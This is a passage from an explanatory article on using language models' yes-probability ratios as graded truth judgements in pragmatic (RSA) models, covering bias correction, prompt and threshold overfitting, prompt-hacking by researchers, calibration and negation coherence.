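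With four examples, the correction raised the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3's accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%. RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, is closer to judging a description. On that test, the correction changed the largest model's accuracy by less than two points and sometimes lowered it.

The choice of empty input also affects accuracy. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 74.2% with "N/A". Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs.

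Truth questions are particularly difficult for this method because an empty input may have a correct answer. "N/A" does not describe a grey desk, so an unbiased model might reasonably score it 0.10. Subtracting the log-odds of that score would add 2.20 to the log-odds of every case and raise a false description from 0.25 to 0.75. If both slots contain "N/A", the model may answer "Yes" because they match. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that the method has limitations on inputs of several sentences when the bias estimate is inaccurate.

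*Batch Calibration* (2023) estimates the bias from a batch of real cases instead. Most of the furniture pairs are false, so this method would treat a correct tendency to answer "No" as bias.

Even an accurate estimate can only remove a shift that all cases share. If the furniture model scores "a grey thing" too low but "a grey desk" correctly, any single correction that fixes the first score will make the second too high. Lu and colleagues found that contextual calibration made accuracy much higher on average, but accuracy still varied widely between example orders.

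## Thresholds and prompts chosen by trial and error

Even after bias is corrected, accuracy still depends on a prompt's wording and examples, so researchers usually try several prompts and keep the one that works best. Jian and Siddharth, for example, refined their template by trial and error. This is a reasonable way to find a good prompt, but researchers will overestimate how well the prompt works if they use the same labelled cases to choose it and to score it.

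A researcher can adjust several things after seeing results, including the wording of the prompt. The table lists five of them, with the choices made in the furniture study.

| Decision | Choice in the paper | What the paper reports about alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | "Does the description apply to the object?" | No list of rejected versions |
| Solved examples | Three | Results for one prompt with six |
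| Spellings of "Yes" and "No" | Not stated | Nothing |
| Threshold | 0.6 with three examples, 0.8 with six | No results at other thresholds |
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Nothing, though Jian's thesis used a related model |

A few options for each decision produce many combinations. Four wordings, three sets of examples, two rules for spellings, five thresholds and two models make 240.

### The best threshold

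Jian and Siddharth chose the threshold for each prompt using the same labelled pairs on which they reported the prompt's accuracy. They disclosed that they used the pairs both to settle choices such as the number of examples and to compare the ratio with the hand-written rule. This left no labelled pairs for testing how well the chosen prompt and threshold would work on new descriptions.

They also do not say which performance measure the threshold was meant to maximise. When most pairs are false, rejecting a doubtful pair is usually correct, so the threshold that maximises accuracy tends to be higher than the one that maximises balanced accuracy.

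The best threshold for six examples was 0.8 in both Jian's thesis and the paper, but the best threshold for three examples rose from 0.5 to 0.6 when the model changed. A threshold chosen for one model therefore needs checking on another.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the effect of choosing thresholds this way, using data from 100 studies with 44,503 participants. The cutoff scores that looked best in individual samples often differed from the best cutoff for the whole population, and they made the questionnaire look more accurate than it was. Larger samples reduced the overestimate of sensitivity, the share of depressed people whom the questionnaire identifies. The error in specificity, the share of other people whom it correctly clears, stayed within one percentage point. Sensitivity was probably harder to estimate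 because few participants in a typical study have depression, so it depends on a small number of cases. Recall in the furniture test is equivalent to sensitivity, and it depends on only 112 true pairs in each assembled set.

The choice of threshold probably inflated the furniture results only slightly, because each prompt has a single threshold and nearby values lead to the same verdict on most pairs. Trying many prompts carries a greater risk of inflating results.

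### What the labels tested and what RSA used

The accuracy test compared yes-or-no verdicts with human labels, but the RSA equations use the ratio itself, without a threshold. With the six-example prompt, for example, a pair that scored 0.75 would count as false in the accuracy test, but its meaning value for the literal listener would still be 0.75.

Two prompts can therefore have the same accuracy and lead to very different predictions. Here are invented ratios from two prompts for "the red one", with the probability that a literal listener would pick each object:

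| Object | Human label | Ratio, prompt A | Ratio, prompt B | Listener, prompt A | Listener, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small red desk | True | 0.98 | 0.95 | 50% | 45% |
| Large red chair | True | 0.97 | 0.62 | 49% | 29% |
| Small yellow desk | False | 0.02 | 0.55 | 1% | 26% |

Both prompts give 100% accuracy at a threshold of 0.6, and both give the two red objects higher scores than the yellow one. But with prompt B, the listener picks the yellow desk about a quarter of the time.

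One way to close this gap is to give RSA the binary values that were tested against the labels, replacing every ratio at or above the threshold with 1 and every other ratio with 0. This discards the degrees of truth that made the ratio attractive and brings back the problem of exact zeros. The alternative is to test the ratios themselves, which requires graded human judgements.

### Why the best of ten prompts looks better than it is

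Suppose a researcher tests ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 95%, on 100 labelled pairs. Each prompt makes five errors on average and has a 12% chance of making two or fewer. If the prompts' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten does this well is 72%. The best prompt's expected score is then 98.0%, but it will still be only 95% accurate on new pairs.

The next table gives the expected best score for other numbers of pairs and prompts, all with a true accuracy of 95%.

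| Labelled pairs | Best of 10 prompts | Best of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| 2,000 | 95.7% | 96.2% |

Testing prompts on more labelled pairs greatly reduces how much the best prompt's score overstates its performance. The score is less inflated for the best of 100 prompts tested on 2,000 pairs than for the best of 10 prompts tested on 100 pairs.

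The scores of real prompts are rarely independent, because a pair that is hard under one wording is often hard under another. Suppose the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of r. Luck that all the prompts share, such as an unusually easy set of pairs, changes every score equally, so it does not affect which prompt scores highest. The rest of the luck is specific to each prompt. Its standard deviation is √(1 − r) times the score's total standard deviation, and the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring prompt shrinks by the same factor. With 100 pairs and ten prompts, the gain of 3.0 points falls to about 1.9 when r is 0.6, and to about 1 when r is 0.9.

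*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found this kind of similarity among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Mania and colleagues offer this similarity as a reason why reusing the same test images for years did less harm than theory predicted. Minor edits to one prompt may produce even more similar answers, but the insurance study showed that rewording a question can reverse many verdicts.

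If the labelled pairs in the furniture test were independent, choosing the best of ten equally good, independent prompts would have added about half a percentage point to the mean accuracy. The pairs come from only four scenes and reuse the same descriptions, so the gain could be larger. Half a point is small next to an accuracy of 97.3%, but the three-example prompt scored only 0.6 points higher than the six-example prompt, so luck could easily explain the difference.

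Choosing the prompt with the highest score is still sensible. If the prompts differ in quality, part of the top prompt's lead is real, and testing the prompts on new labelled pairs will show how much.

### Choosing prompts with very few labels

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) observed that researchers making early claims about few-shot learning often gave the model only a handful of labelled examples but used many more, which they didn't count, to choose the prompt. To find out how well prompts can be chosen without the extra data, they tested nine models, including GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces. For each kind, they had about a dozen prompts and only five labelled examples to choose between them. In one method, they had the model predict each example from the other four and kept the prompt that led to the best predictions.

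The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best available ones. For most model sizes, they had only about a 56% chance of beating an average prompt. With the largest GPT-3, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. These models are now old, but even with a better model, five examples are too few to distinguish between a dozen similar prompts.

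Programs can now do the trial and error. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller OpenAI models in up to three rounds. After the first round, the program showed GPT-5 which answers its last revision had corrected and which it had made wrong. The program usually kept the prompt with the highest accuracy on a validation set, the labelled data used to compare prompts. Mitra and Mahmud then tested that prompt on held-out questions, which were not used in the search. Across the 17 searches that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 points on the held-out ones.

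The task most like judging descriptions was a yes-or-no question about whether a statement is hearsay under American law. Validation accuracy rose by 12 points for one model and 20 for the other, but held-out accuracy fell by 2 points for the first and rose by 2 for the second. The validation set had only 25 questions, so a 12-point gain meant three more correct answers.

For the first model, the new prompt corrected eight of the 49 held-out answers and made nine others wrong. Accuracy fell by only one answer, but the changes would not cancel out in a meaning function, where each score affects how a listener interprets a particular description.

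In a separate experiment, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately let the search learn from the test questions. Accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld those questions.

Other recent work also shows that a small set of examples can be a poor guide for choosing a prompt. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by more than 8 percentage points on 120 new ones. In *MAGE* (2026), an automated search with 30 examples produced prompts that scored 34.0%, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt chosen on 24 tasks did better, raising the average score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the original 24 was larger, a difference the paper attributes to choosing the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge.

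Tuning on a larger set of examples can prevent most of the overfitting. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) refined prompts on 150 clinical notes and found no noticeable drop in agreement on another 150 held-out notes.

### Prompt-hacking

Trial and error is more dangerous when the researcher wants a particular conclusion. P-hacking is the practice of trying one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) apply the idea to researchers who adjust a prompt until the model's output supports the result they wanted. They also coin the term "PARKing", for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". For example, a researcher who wanted to show that language models are pragmatic speakers could keep changing the truth question until the model's preferences agreed with RSA. There is no sign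 that Jian and Siddharth did this, and their conclusions were unfavourable to the model and to their own prompt.

Kosch and Feger advise against using language models for most data analysis, partly because the same prompt can produce different outputs. That objection barely applies to a ratio read directly from a fixed open model, because the ratio should be almost identical every time. But researchers can still choose the prompt, and that remains a problem.

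Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much this freedom matters by repeating 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. One task was to label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher might use the labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 hypotheses of this kind, first with human labels and then with each model's labels.

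In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. When there was a real difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. These figures are high partly because 18 models with five prompts each give a dishonest researcher 90 combinations to try. But even with only the seven best models, a researcher could produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases.

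Honest researchers also run a considerable risk of reaching the wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen combination would lead to one, giving equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. The risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with 53% for labels assigned at random. It was highest when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

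Whether a prompt was detailed or brief, and whether it included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the study's statistical model could explain. Changing the prompt and model can still reverse a conclusion, so no general style of prompt reliably prevents such reversals.

### Refining a prompt fairly

Leaving prompts unrefined would cause different errors. A model may interpret a description correctly and still score badly because the prompt leads it to begin with something other than "Yes" or "No". *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared standard benchmark prompts with more structured ones, some of them produced by automated search. The structured prompts raised scores by 6% on average and changed the ranking of the models on five of seven benchmarks. A single fixed prompt can therefore put some models at a disadvantage. *Prompting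 as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also defends prompting as a way to explore how models behave that is fast and takes few resources.

Researchers can keep these benefits if they separate exploring from testing. In a study like the furniture test, they could work as follows:

1. Divide the labelled data by scene before writing any prompts. A random split of the pairs would put the same descriptions in both halves. Splitting by TUNA file would not be enough either, because the 420 files appear to repeat the same seven scenes.
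2. Use only the development scenes to choose the wording, examples, spellings and threshold, and keep every version with its score.
3. Write down the final choices, including how to treat cases where "Yes" and "No" together have very little probability, and then run the test scenes once.
4. Report the result for the chosen prompt and the range across all the reasonable prompts, including the range of any later result, such as the correlation with RSA.

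An automated search needs the same separation. Every prompt the program tries counts as an attempt, and the program must never have access to the test labels.

Researchers could also fix the threshold at 0.5 from the start. Accuracy might be lower, but there would be no threshold to tune.

Even a separate test set may be too easy if it resembles the development data. *TextReg* (2026) warns that an optimised prompt can keep working on new cases from the same source but do worse on related tasks. Anyone who refines a prompt on descriptions of furniture should therefore also test it on descriptions of something else, such as fruit, before using it as a general meaning function.

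Preregistration, or publishing the choices in advance, is harder to enforce with language models than with human participants because a researcher can secretly run the whole study on an existing model and then preregister the version that worked. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose committing to the full procedure and then running it on the next suitable model released. For the four companies they followed, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

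Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on 20 models with 11 set-ups, which varied the prompt and the sampling settings. In one task, the models compared food diaries from two consecutive days. The second day had fewer calories in about half of the 100 pairs, so a researcher who claimed that people had cut down would be wrong. A set-up counted as hacked if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Of 44 hacked results, 32 (73%) did not recur on the next model. In a second task, which asked whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, 17 of 23 hacked results did not recur.

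The food-diary result is less impressive than it looks because the 53% threshold is low. About 24% of valid results in the published table reached it, so about 76% of results on the next model should miss it even if the previous result made no difference. The hacks therefore seem to have worked mostly by luck, which does not carry over to a new model. A standard significance test would have required 59%, and only two results reached that level.

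The same procedure could work for the yes-probability ratio if the next model's token probabilities are available. Researchers who cannot wait for that model can still publish every prompt they tried, as Kosch and Feger recommend, and as Baumann and colleagues do too.

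## What the number measures: truth, confidence, degree or agreement

Accuracy against yes-or-no labels measures how often the ratio falls on the correct side of a threshold, but it doesn't show what an intermediate value means. If a model scores "The desk is large" at 0.7, the number could mean at least four things.

| Reading | What 0.7 would mean | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "Large" has an exact definition, and the model is 70% sure that the desk meets it | About 70% of the cases scored 0.7 should be true, and a score should move to 0 or 1 once the prompt supplies the missing fact |
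| Degree of truth | The desk is fairly large, and there is nothing more to find out | The score should stay near 0.7 when the prompt gives exact measurements, and should rise steadily for wider desks |
| Agreement | 70% of people would answer "Yes" | Ask people |
| Token propensity | The model would write "Yes" in 70% of the replies that begin with "Yes" or "No" | Generate many replies at a temperature of 1 and count |

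These readings can give different numbers for the same sentence, such as "The desk is large". Suppose a shop's catalogue calls any desk over 140 cm wide "large", and 70% of its desks qualify. A judge who knows this but hasn't seen the desk should be 70% confident that it is large, although the sentence is either fully true or fully false. Now suppose the catalogue has no definition and the desk is in full view, 145 cm wide. Everybody might agree that it is fairly large, which would make the sentence true to degree 0.7. If they had to answer yes or no, 95 people in 100 might still say "Yes" because it is the closer answer. A model with a yes-bias might put 99% of its probability on "Yes".

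Confidence and degree also follow different logical rules. In standard fuzzy logic, the truth value of "A and B" is the smaller of the truth values of A and B. If "The desk is large" is true to degree 0.7 and its negation to degree 0.3, then "The desk is large and it is not large" is true to degree 0.3. Someone who is 70% confident that the desk meets an exact definition of "large" should give the same contradiction a probability of 0.

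Every ratio measures token propensity by construction, but the other three readings need evidence. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction for scientific uses of language models, where the observable probabilities are for sequences of tokens but the researcher wants probabilities for states of the world.

A meaning function should return literal truth or a degree of it. Jian and Siddharth's prompt lists all four features of each piece of furniture, so a ratio of 0.7 in their data is unlikely to reflect uncertainty about the object. It could reflect a vague word such as "large", but it could also reflect an odd phrase or a confusing prompt.

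### Does the judge answer about literal truth?

Suppose all five desks in a room are red and somebody says "Some of the desks are red." The sentence is literally true, but most listeners would infer that at least one desk is another colour. A judge of literal truth should score the sentence near 1. A low score would mean that the judge had included the implied meaning, which an RSA model would then add again.

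Three versions of the room make a simple test:

| Red desks | Literal judge | Judge who reads "some" as "some but not all" |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Three of five | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| None | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The last two rows test whether the model understands the scene, to rule out bad counting as the cause of a low score in the first row.

Moore's paradox provides a harder test. "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" is absurd to assert, but it can easily be true, since many gates are closed without the speaker believing they are. *Assertion and Belief* gave 12 models 200 such sentences, attributed each one to a speaker called Robin and asked "Does what Robin says make sense?" The models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("The side gate is closed,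 but it isn't"). People rank the three types in the same order.

The answers also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds "but I don't believe that", which is sensible. This setting raised acceptance of such sentences by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. It raised acceptance of the ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points. Answers to "Does it make sense?" therefore reflect the act of speaking as well as the content.

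The study also asked the plain truth question, "Is what Robin says true?", in 12 different situations. Each described whether the gate was closed, what evidence Robin had, what Robin believed and what Robin was doing. The Moorean sentence is literally true in the seven where the gate is closed and Robin doesn't believe it is. The appendix reports the answers as shares that add up to 1 across the 12 situations, so a perfectly literal judge would have a share of 1/7, or about 0.14, in each of those seven and 0 in the other five.

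The results for nine models, ranging from one with 3.7 billion parameters to Claude Haiku 5.5, very nearly match this pattern. Claude Haiku's shares were 0.14 in all seven situations, 0.03 in one where Robin reads false notes aloud, and 0 in the rest.

The contrast with the other questions is clearest in the classic case, where the gate is closed but Robin has no evidence and no opinion:

| Model | Share of "true" answers (literal judge: 0.14) | Probability that Robin would say it | Probability of this situation, given that Robin said it |
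|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

These models treated the sentence as true in a situation where they also predicted that Robin would almost never say it. This is good evidence that a question about truth can get a literal answer even when the sentence is very odd.

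The evidence has two gaps. The shares don't show how often a model answered "Yes", because a model that said "Yes" half the time in each of the seven situations would also have shares of 0.14. And the models reasoned before they answered, whereas the yes-probability ratio usually comes from a single pass without reasoning, where literal truth might be harder to separate from oddness.

The wording of the question also matters. "Is what Robin says true?" leaves little doubt that the question is about truth, but Jian and Siddharth asked whether a description "applies" to an object, which could mean that the description is suitable. That might be one reason their model rejected so many true phrases with "thing". Asking both "Is it true that this is a grey thing?" and "Would somebody call this a grey thing?" about the same desks would show whether the low scores came from a judgement about truth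 or about usage.

### Graded adjectives and conditionals

One theory uses thresholds to explain how words like "strong" and "large" can be true to a degree. "Jack is strong" means that Jack's strength exceeds some value θ, and the word is vague because θ is uncertain. Suppose θ is 50 with probability 0.2, 60 with probability 0.5 and 70 with probability 0.3. A player with a strength of 65 exceeds only the first two thresholds, so "strong" is true of that player to degree 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

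If the thresholds belong to different people, the same sum gives the share of people who would call the player strong, so degree and agreement are the same number. They differ when people all see a case as borderline, as with the desk in full view.

Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, compared a model's thresholds with people's. They used code-davinci-002, a long-outdated OpenAI model for writing code. The prompt described a game of tug-of-war in which players' strengths averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The model then had to translate a sentence such as "Jack is strong" into a line of code stating that Jack's strength was above some number. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave this line with each threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. About 30 people set the threshold for the same sentences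 with a slider.

For sentences without a negation, such as "Jack is very strong", the model's distribution was significantly similar to the human one. The same was true of only half of the sentences with a negation, such as "Jack is not weak". The model did worse on a second set of sentences about how weak Jack was, where it consistently set the threshold too high. In that set, only the control sentence, "Jack has at most average strength", matched the human answers.

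The good matches depended partly on a correction. Lipkin and colleagues multiplied the model's log-probabilities by a constant, which works like changing the temperature, before comparing them with people's answers. They chose the constant for each sentence using the human data for the other sentences. The human data therefore affected the spread of the distribution but not the order of the thresholds.

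The study scored lines of code rather than yes-or-no answers. To test the ratio directly, one could ask a model "Is Jack strong?" for players of every strength from 0 to 100 and compare its ratios with the share of people who say "Yes" at each point. A ratio that jumps from 0.01 to 0.99 between two neighbouring strengths would be a poor measure of degree of truth, even if the jump came in the right place.

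Conditional sentences show that a graded judgement can mix truth or probability with other factors, such as relevance. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds wrong even if Mark's TV nearly always works, because the socks are irrelevant. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026) asked four open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to rate the probability and acceptability of 144 conditionals separately, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They then compared these ratings with human ratings from an earlier study.

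The next table shows the average ratings converted to the original scale. The models' ratings in the last four rows come from prompts without solved examples.

| Relation between the two halves | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 25 | 13 to 30 across all models and prompts |
| The first half counts against the second | 24 | 23 to 31 across all models and prompts |
| The first half supports the second: Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 51 |
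| The same: Llama 3.1 70B | 69 | 54 |
| The same: Qwen2.5 7B | 69 | 56 |
| The same: Qwen2.5 72B | 69 | 66 |

Three of the four models were much less likely than people to accept the good conditionals. The largest Qwen model came close to the human average, but the larger Llama model did little better than the smaller one.

People's ratings of the conditionals did not differ reliably between probability and acceptability, so asking about probability did not stop them from objecting to irrelevance. When given solved examples, the models rated the same conditionals 5 to 12 points higher for probability than for acceptability. A model may therefore separate two questions that people treat alike, and close agreement with human ratings does not always show that a score measures truth alone.

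Orth and colleagues also compared the ratings a model gave when asked for a judgement with the probability the same model assigned to the sentence as a piece of text. The two measures correlated only weakly, with Pearson's correlations between 0.07 and 0.19 and Spearman's between 0.19 and 0.33. Adjusting for sentence length made the relationship somewhat stronger, but it was still modest.

The yes-probability ratio combines features of both methods. It is a token probability, but the token answers a question and is not part of the description. If the ratio behaves like the ratings, it depends little on how often people write a phrase, as a meaning function requires. But the ratings were written numbers, so the ratio may behave differently. A researcher could check by computing the probability of each description as text and seeing whether it predicts the ratio among descriptions that are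 all true.

### Calibration error and how to reduce it

The confidence reading has the most developed test, which is whether the scores are calibrated, or match frequencies. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, calculate by sorting answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

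Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, and the two terms between the bars are the share of correct answers and the average confidence in that bin. For a meaning function, these terms would be the share of true descriptions and the average ratio. An error of 0 means perfect calibration.

Real scores can be far from calibrated. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a language model choose the better of two answers, A or B, for 490 pairs. The score was the yes-probability ratio, with A and B in place of yes and no. Where the score averaged 0.69, answer A was better in only 36% of pairs.

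Recalibration replaces each score with one that fits the frequencies better. The simplest method divides the log-odds ℓ by a temperature T. A logistic fit replaces ℓ with aℓ + b, so it can also remove a constant bias towards one answer. The table applies both methods to Landesberg's five bins, with T = 7 for the first and a = 0.14 and b = −0.24 for the second. These are approximately the best-fitting values when every bin has equal weight.

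| Range of scores | Average score | How often A was better | Score after temperature | Score after logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Mean error of the five bins | 0.27 | | 0.10 | 0.08 |

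Both methods greatly reduce the error, though the improvement would be smaller on new data because the example fits and tests the correction on the same data. The corrected scores are also much less extreme. After the logistic fit, they range only from 0.33 to 0.58, because even the judge's most confident choices were often wrong. Calibration makes the scores reflect how little the judge can distinguish, without improving its ability to do so.

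Neither method can correct the order in which the scores rank the cases. Answer A was better more often at an average score of 0.31 than at 0.69, and every correction of this kind still gives the cases at 0.69 the higher score. The reversal may be partly due to chance, since most scores were below 0.2 or above 0.8 and the middle bins presumably contained few pairs.

A correction fitted to one kind of question may also fail on another. Michael and colleagues prompted 11 models to state their confidence in their answers. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty. For Llama 3.1 70B, average confidence was 86% on an English reading test where it scored 92%, and 90% on a set of logic puzzles where it scored 38%. A correction fitted to the reading test would have raised this model's confidence on the puzzles, which was already far too high.

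People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It suggests that anyone recalibrating a meaning function should use the kind of descriptions it will judge. Fitting it to easy phrases such as "a red desk" might make its scores for longer or stranger phrases worse.

Vague words pose a more basic problem for recalibration, because no answer key lists which desks are truly large. One can instead fit the scores to the share of people who say "Yes", as one could with the human judgements in the insurance study. The corrected score then measures agreement, but recalibration does not show whether the original score measured truth, confidence, degree or agreement.

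### Stated probabilities against token probabilities

A researcher can also simply ask the model for a probability and read the number it writes. Landesberg tried this on the same 490 pairs with the question "What is the probability that A is better than B?" The mean error of the five bins was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the token probabilities. Other comparisons from 2026 disagree about the size of the difference:

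| Study | Task | Token probabilities | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg | Choosing the better of two answers | Mean bin error 0.27 | Mean bin error 0.12 |
| Michael and colleagues | Questions with a known right answer | Expected calibration error close to that of stated probabilities | Slightly better in most cases |

Landesberg attributes the gap to the answer format. A model that can only answer "A" or "B" selects one and gives it nearly all the probability, even when it is wrong, whereas asking for a probability makes the model account for its uncertainty. This fits Gulati and Wunder's finding that ratios bunched near 0 and 1 when models judged solutions to mathematics problems.

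The two studies measured token probabilities under very different conditions. Michael and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, which wrote out their reasoning before they answered. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is bound to have a high probability next. They acknowledge that this undermines the comparison, which they published because they had committed to it in advance. Landesberg's set-up is closer to the usual yes-probability ratio, although the model chooses between two answers instead of judging one description.

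The error measures also differ. Landesberg weights all five bins equally, while the expected calibration error gives more weight to bins with more cases. Since most of the token scores were in the two outer bins, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37, a weighted average would probably have been higher than 0.27.

On this evidence, stated probabilities are at least as well calibrated as token probabilities, and may be much better calibrated for quick judgements. However, models tend to state round numbers. In a task about life expectancy, 91% of the confidence values stated by models without built-in reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of the token probabilities that Michael and colleagues recorded. Coarse values create ties, and a meaning function that gives two objects the same score cannot help a listener choose between them. Stated values can also be badly wrong in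 the middle of the scale. In pairs where Landesberg's judge put the probability that A was the better answer at 0.69 on average, A was better only 46% of the time.

### A sentence and its negation

Scores can be checked for coherence with each other as well as for calibration against the facts. The simplest coherence test is the negation rule, under which a consistent judge's scores for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The test needs no labels, so it is easy to run on any set of descriptions.

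A set of scores can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A model that scores every sentence and every negation at 0.5 is perfectly coherent, but its scores don't distinguish true sentences from false ones. Another model's scores could match frequencies very well for plain sentences but be far too low for their negations.

The four readings differ on whether the values for a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, as the test requires. Confidence should meet this requirement, because exactly one of the two sentences is true. Degrees of truth should too, under the usual rule that "not A" has the value 1 minus the value of A. Agreement need not, because many people may refuse to call a brick-coloured desk either "red" or "not red", and the two shares of "Yes" can then add up to less than 1. The values need not add up to 1 for token propensity either.

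In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran this test on the yes-probability ratio itself. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. In 100 of them, the task was to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For every label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which made 480 pairs of questions.

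They ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, scored it in two ways, and compared both with Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability instead of text.

| Source of the scores | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Pairs with both scores on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, yes-probability ratio | 0.293 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 12% |
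| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 7% |

Qwen's yes-probability ratio came out as "No" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. The scores were no less inconsistent where the model was confident, so discarding the middling ones would not have solved the problem.

Qwen's ratios were also too low when Li and colleagues asked whether the label was one of the other two, which means the same as "not X" but contains no negation. Misreading "not" therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the difficulty seems to be with the broader statement, not just its wording.

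One correction for yes-bias takes half the difference between the plain and negated log-odds, which assumes that both questions have the same bias. If only the negated question is biased, toward "no" by an amount c, the plain log-odds are t and the negated ones are −t − c, so the formula gives t + c/2. The correction would then raise every plain score by c/2, even though those scores were already right. Asking a third question without "not", as Li and colleagues did, helps to show where the bias lies.

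Newer and larger models can do much better on simple checks. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), seven frontier models gave probabilities for sets of possibilities of which exactly one had to be true. For every model, the median difference between the sum of these probabilities and 1 was at most 0.02. But the models wrote hundreds of tokens of reasoning per answer, so the result doesn't show that their first-token ratios would be equally coherent.

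No model can be expected to be exactly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs it measured met all of its coherence conditions exactly. Most sets of probabilities needed only modest adjustments to become coherent, so the size of a violation is more informative than its presence.

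### Are the scores beliefs?

If the ratio measures confidence, one can ask whether a language model has beliefs to be confident about. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that some models may. They also propose almost the same ratio as a measure of credence, the philosophers' term for strength of belief:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of all the ways the model could agree when asked "Is it the case that p?", including "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more". ds(p) is the total for all the ways it could disagree. Hofweber and colleagues divide by as(p) + ds(p) to leave out replies, such as refusals, that have nothing to do with whether the model believes p. The yes-probability ratio approximates this result by counting only "Yes" and "No".

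They argue that a belief, unlike an act of imagination, is defective simply because it is false. Training a language model on text adjusts its internal states only to predict how the text continues. If the text contains a common error, a state that leads the model to repeat the error is working as intended. On this view, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed representation of the world.

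Further training can change what a model's internal states are for. If human raters reward truthful answers, or a camera connects the model to its surroundings, its internal states can be judged partly by whether they are true, and they can count as beliefs. The same could hold if designers deliberately trained the model on true text. An instruction-tuned judge such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct might therefore have beliefs while its base version has none.

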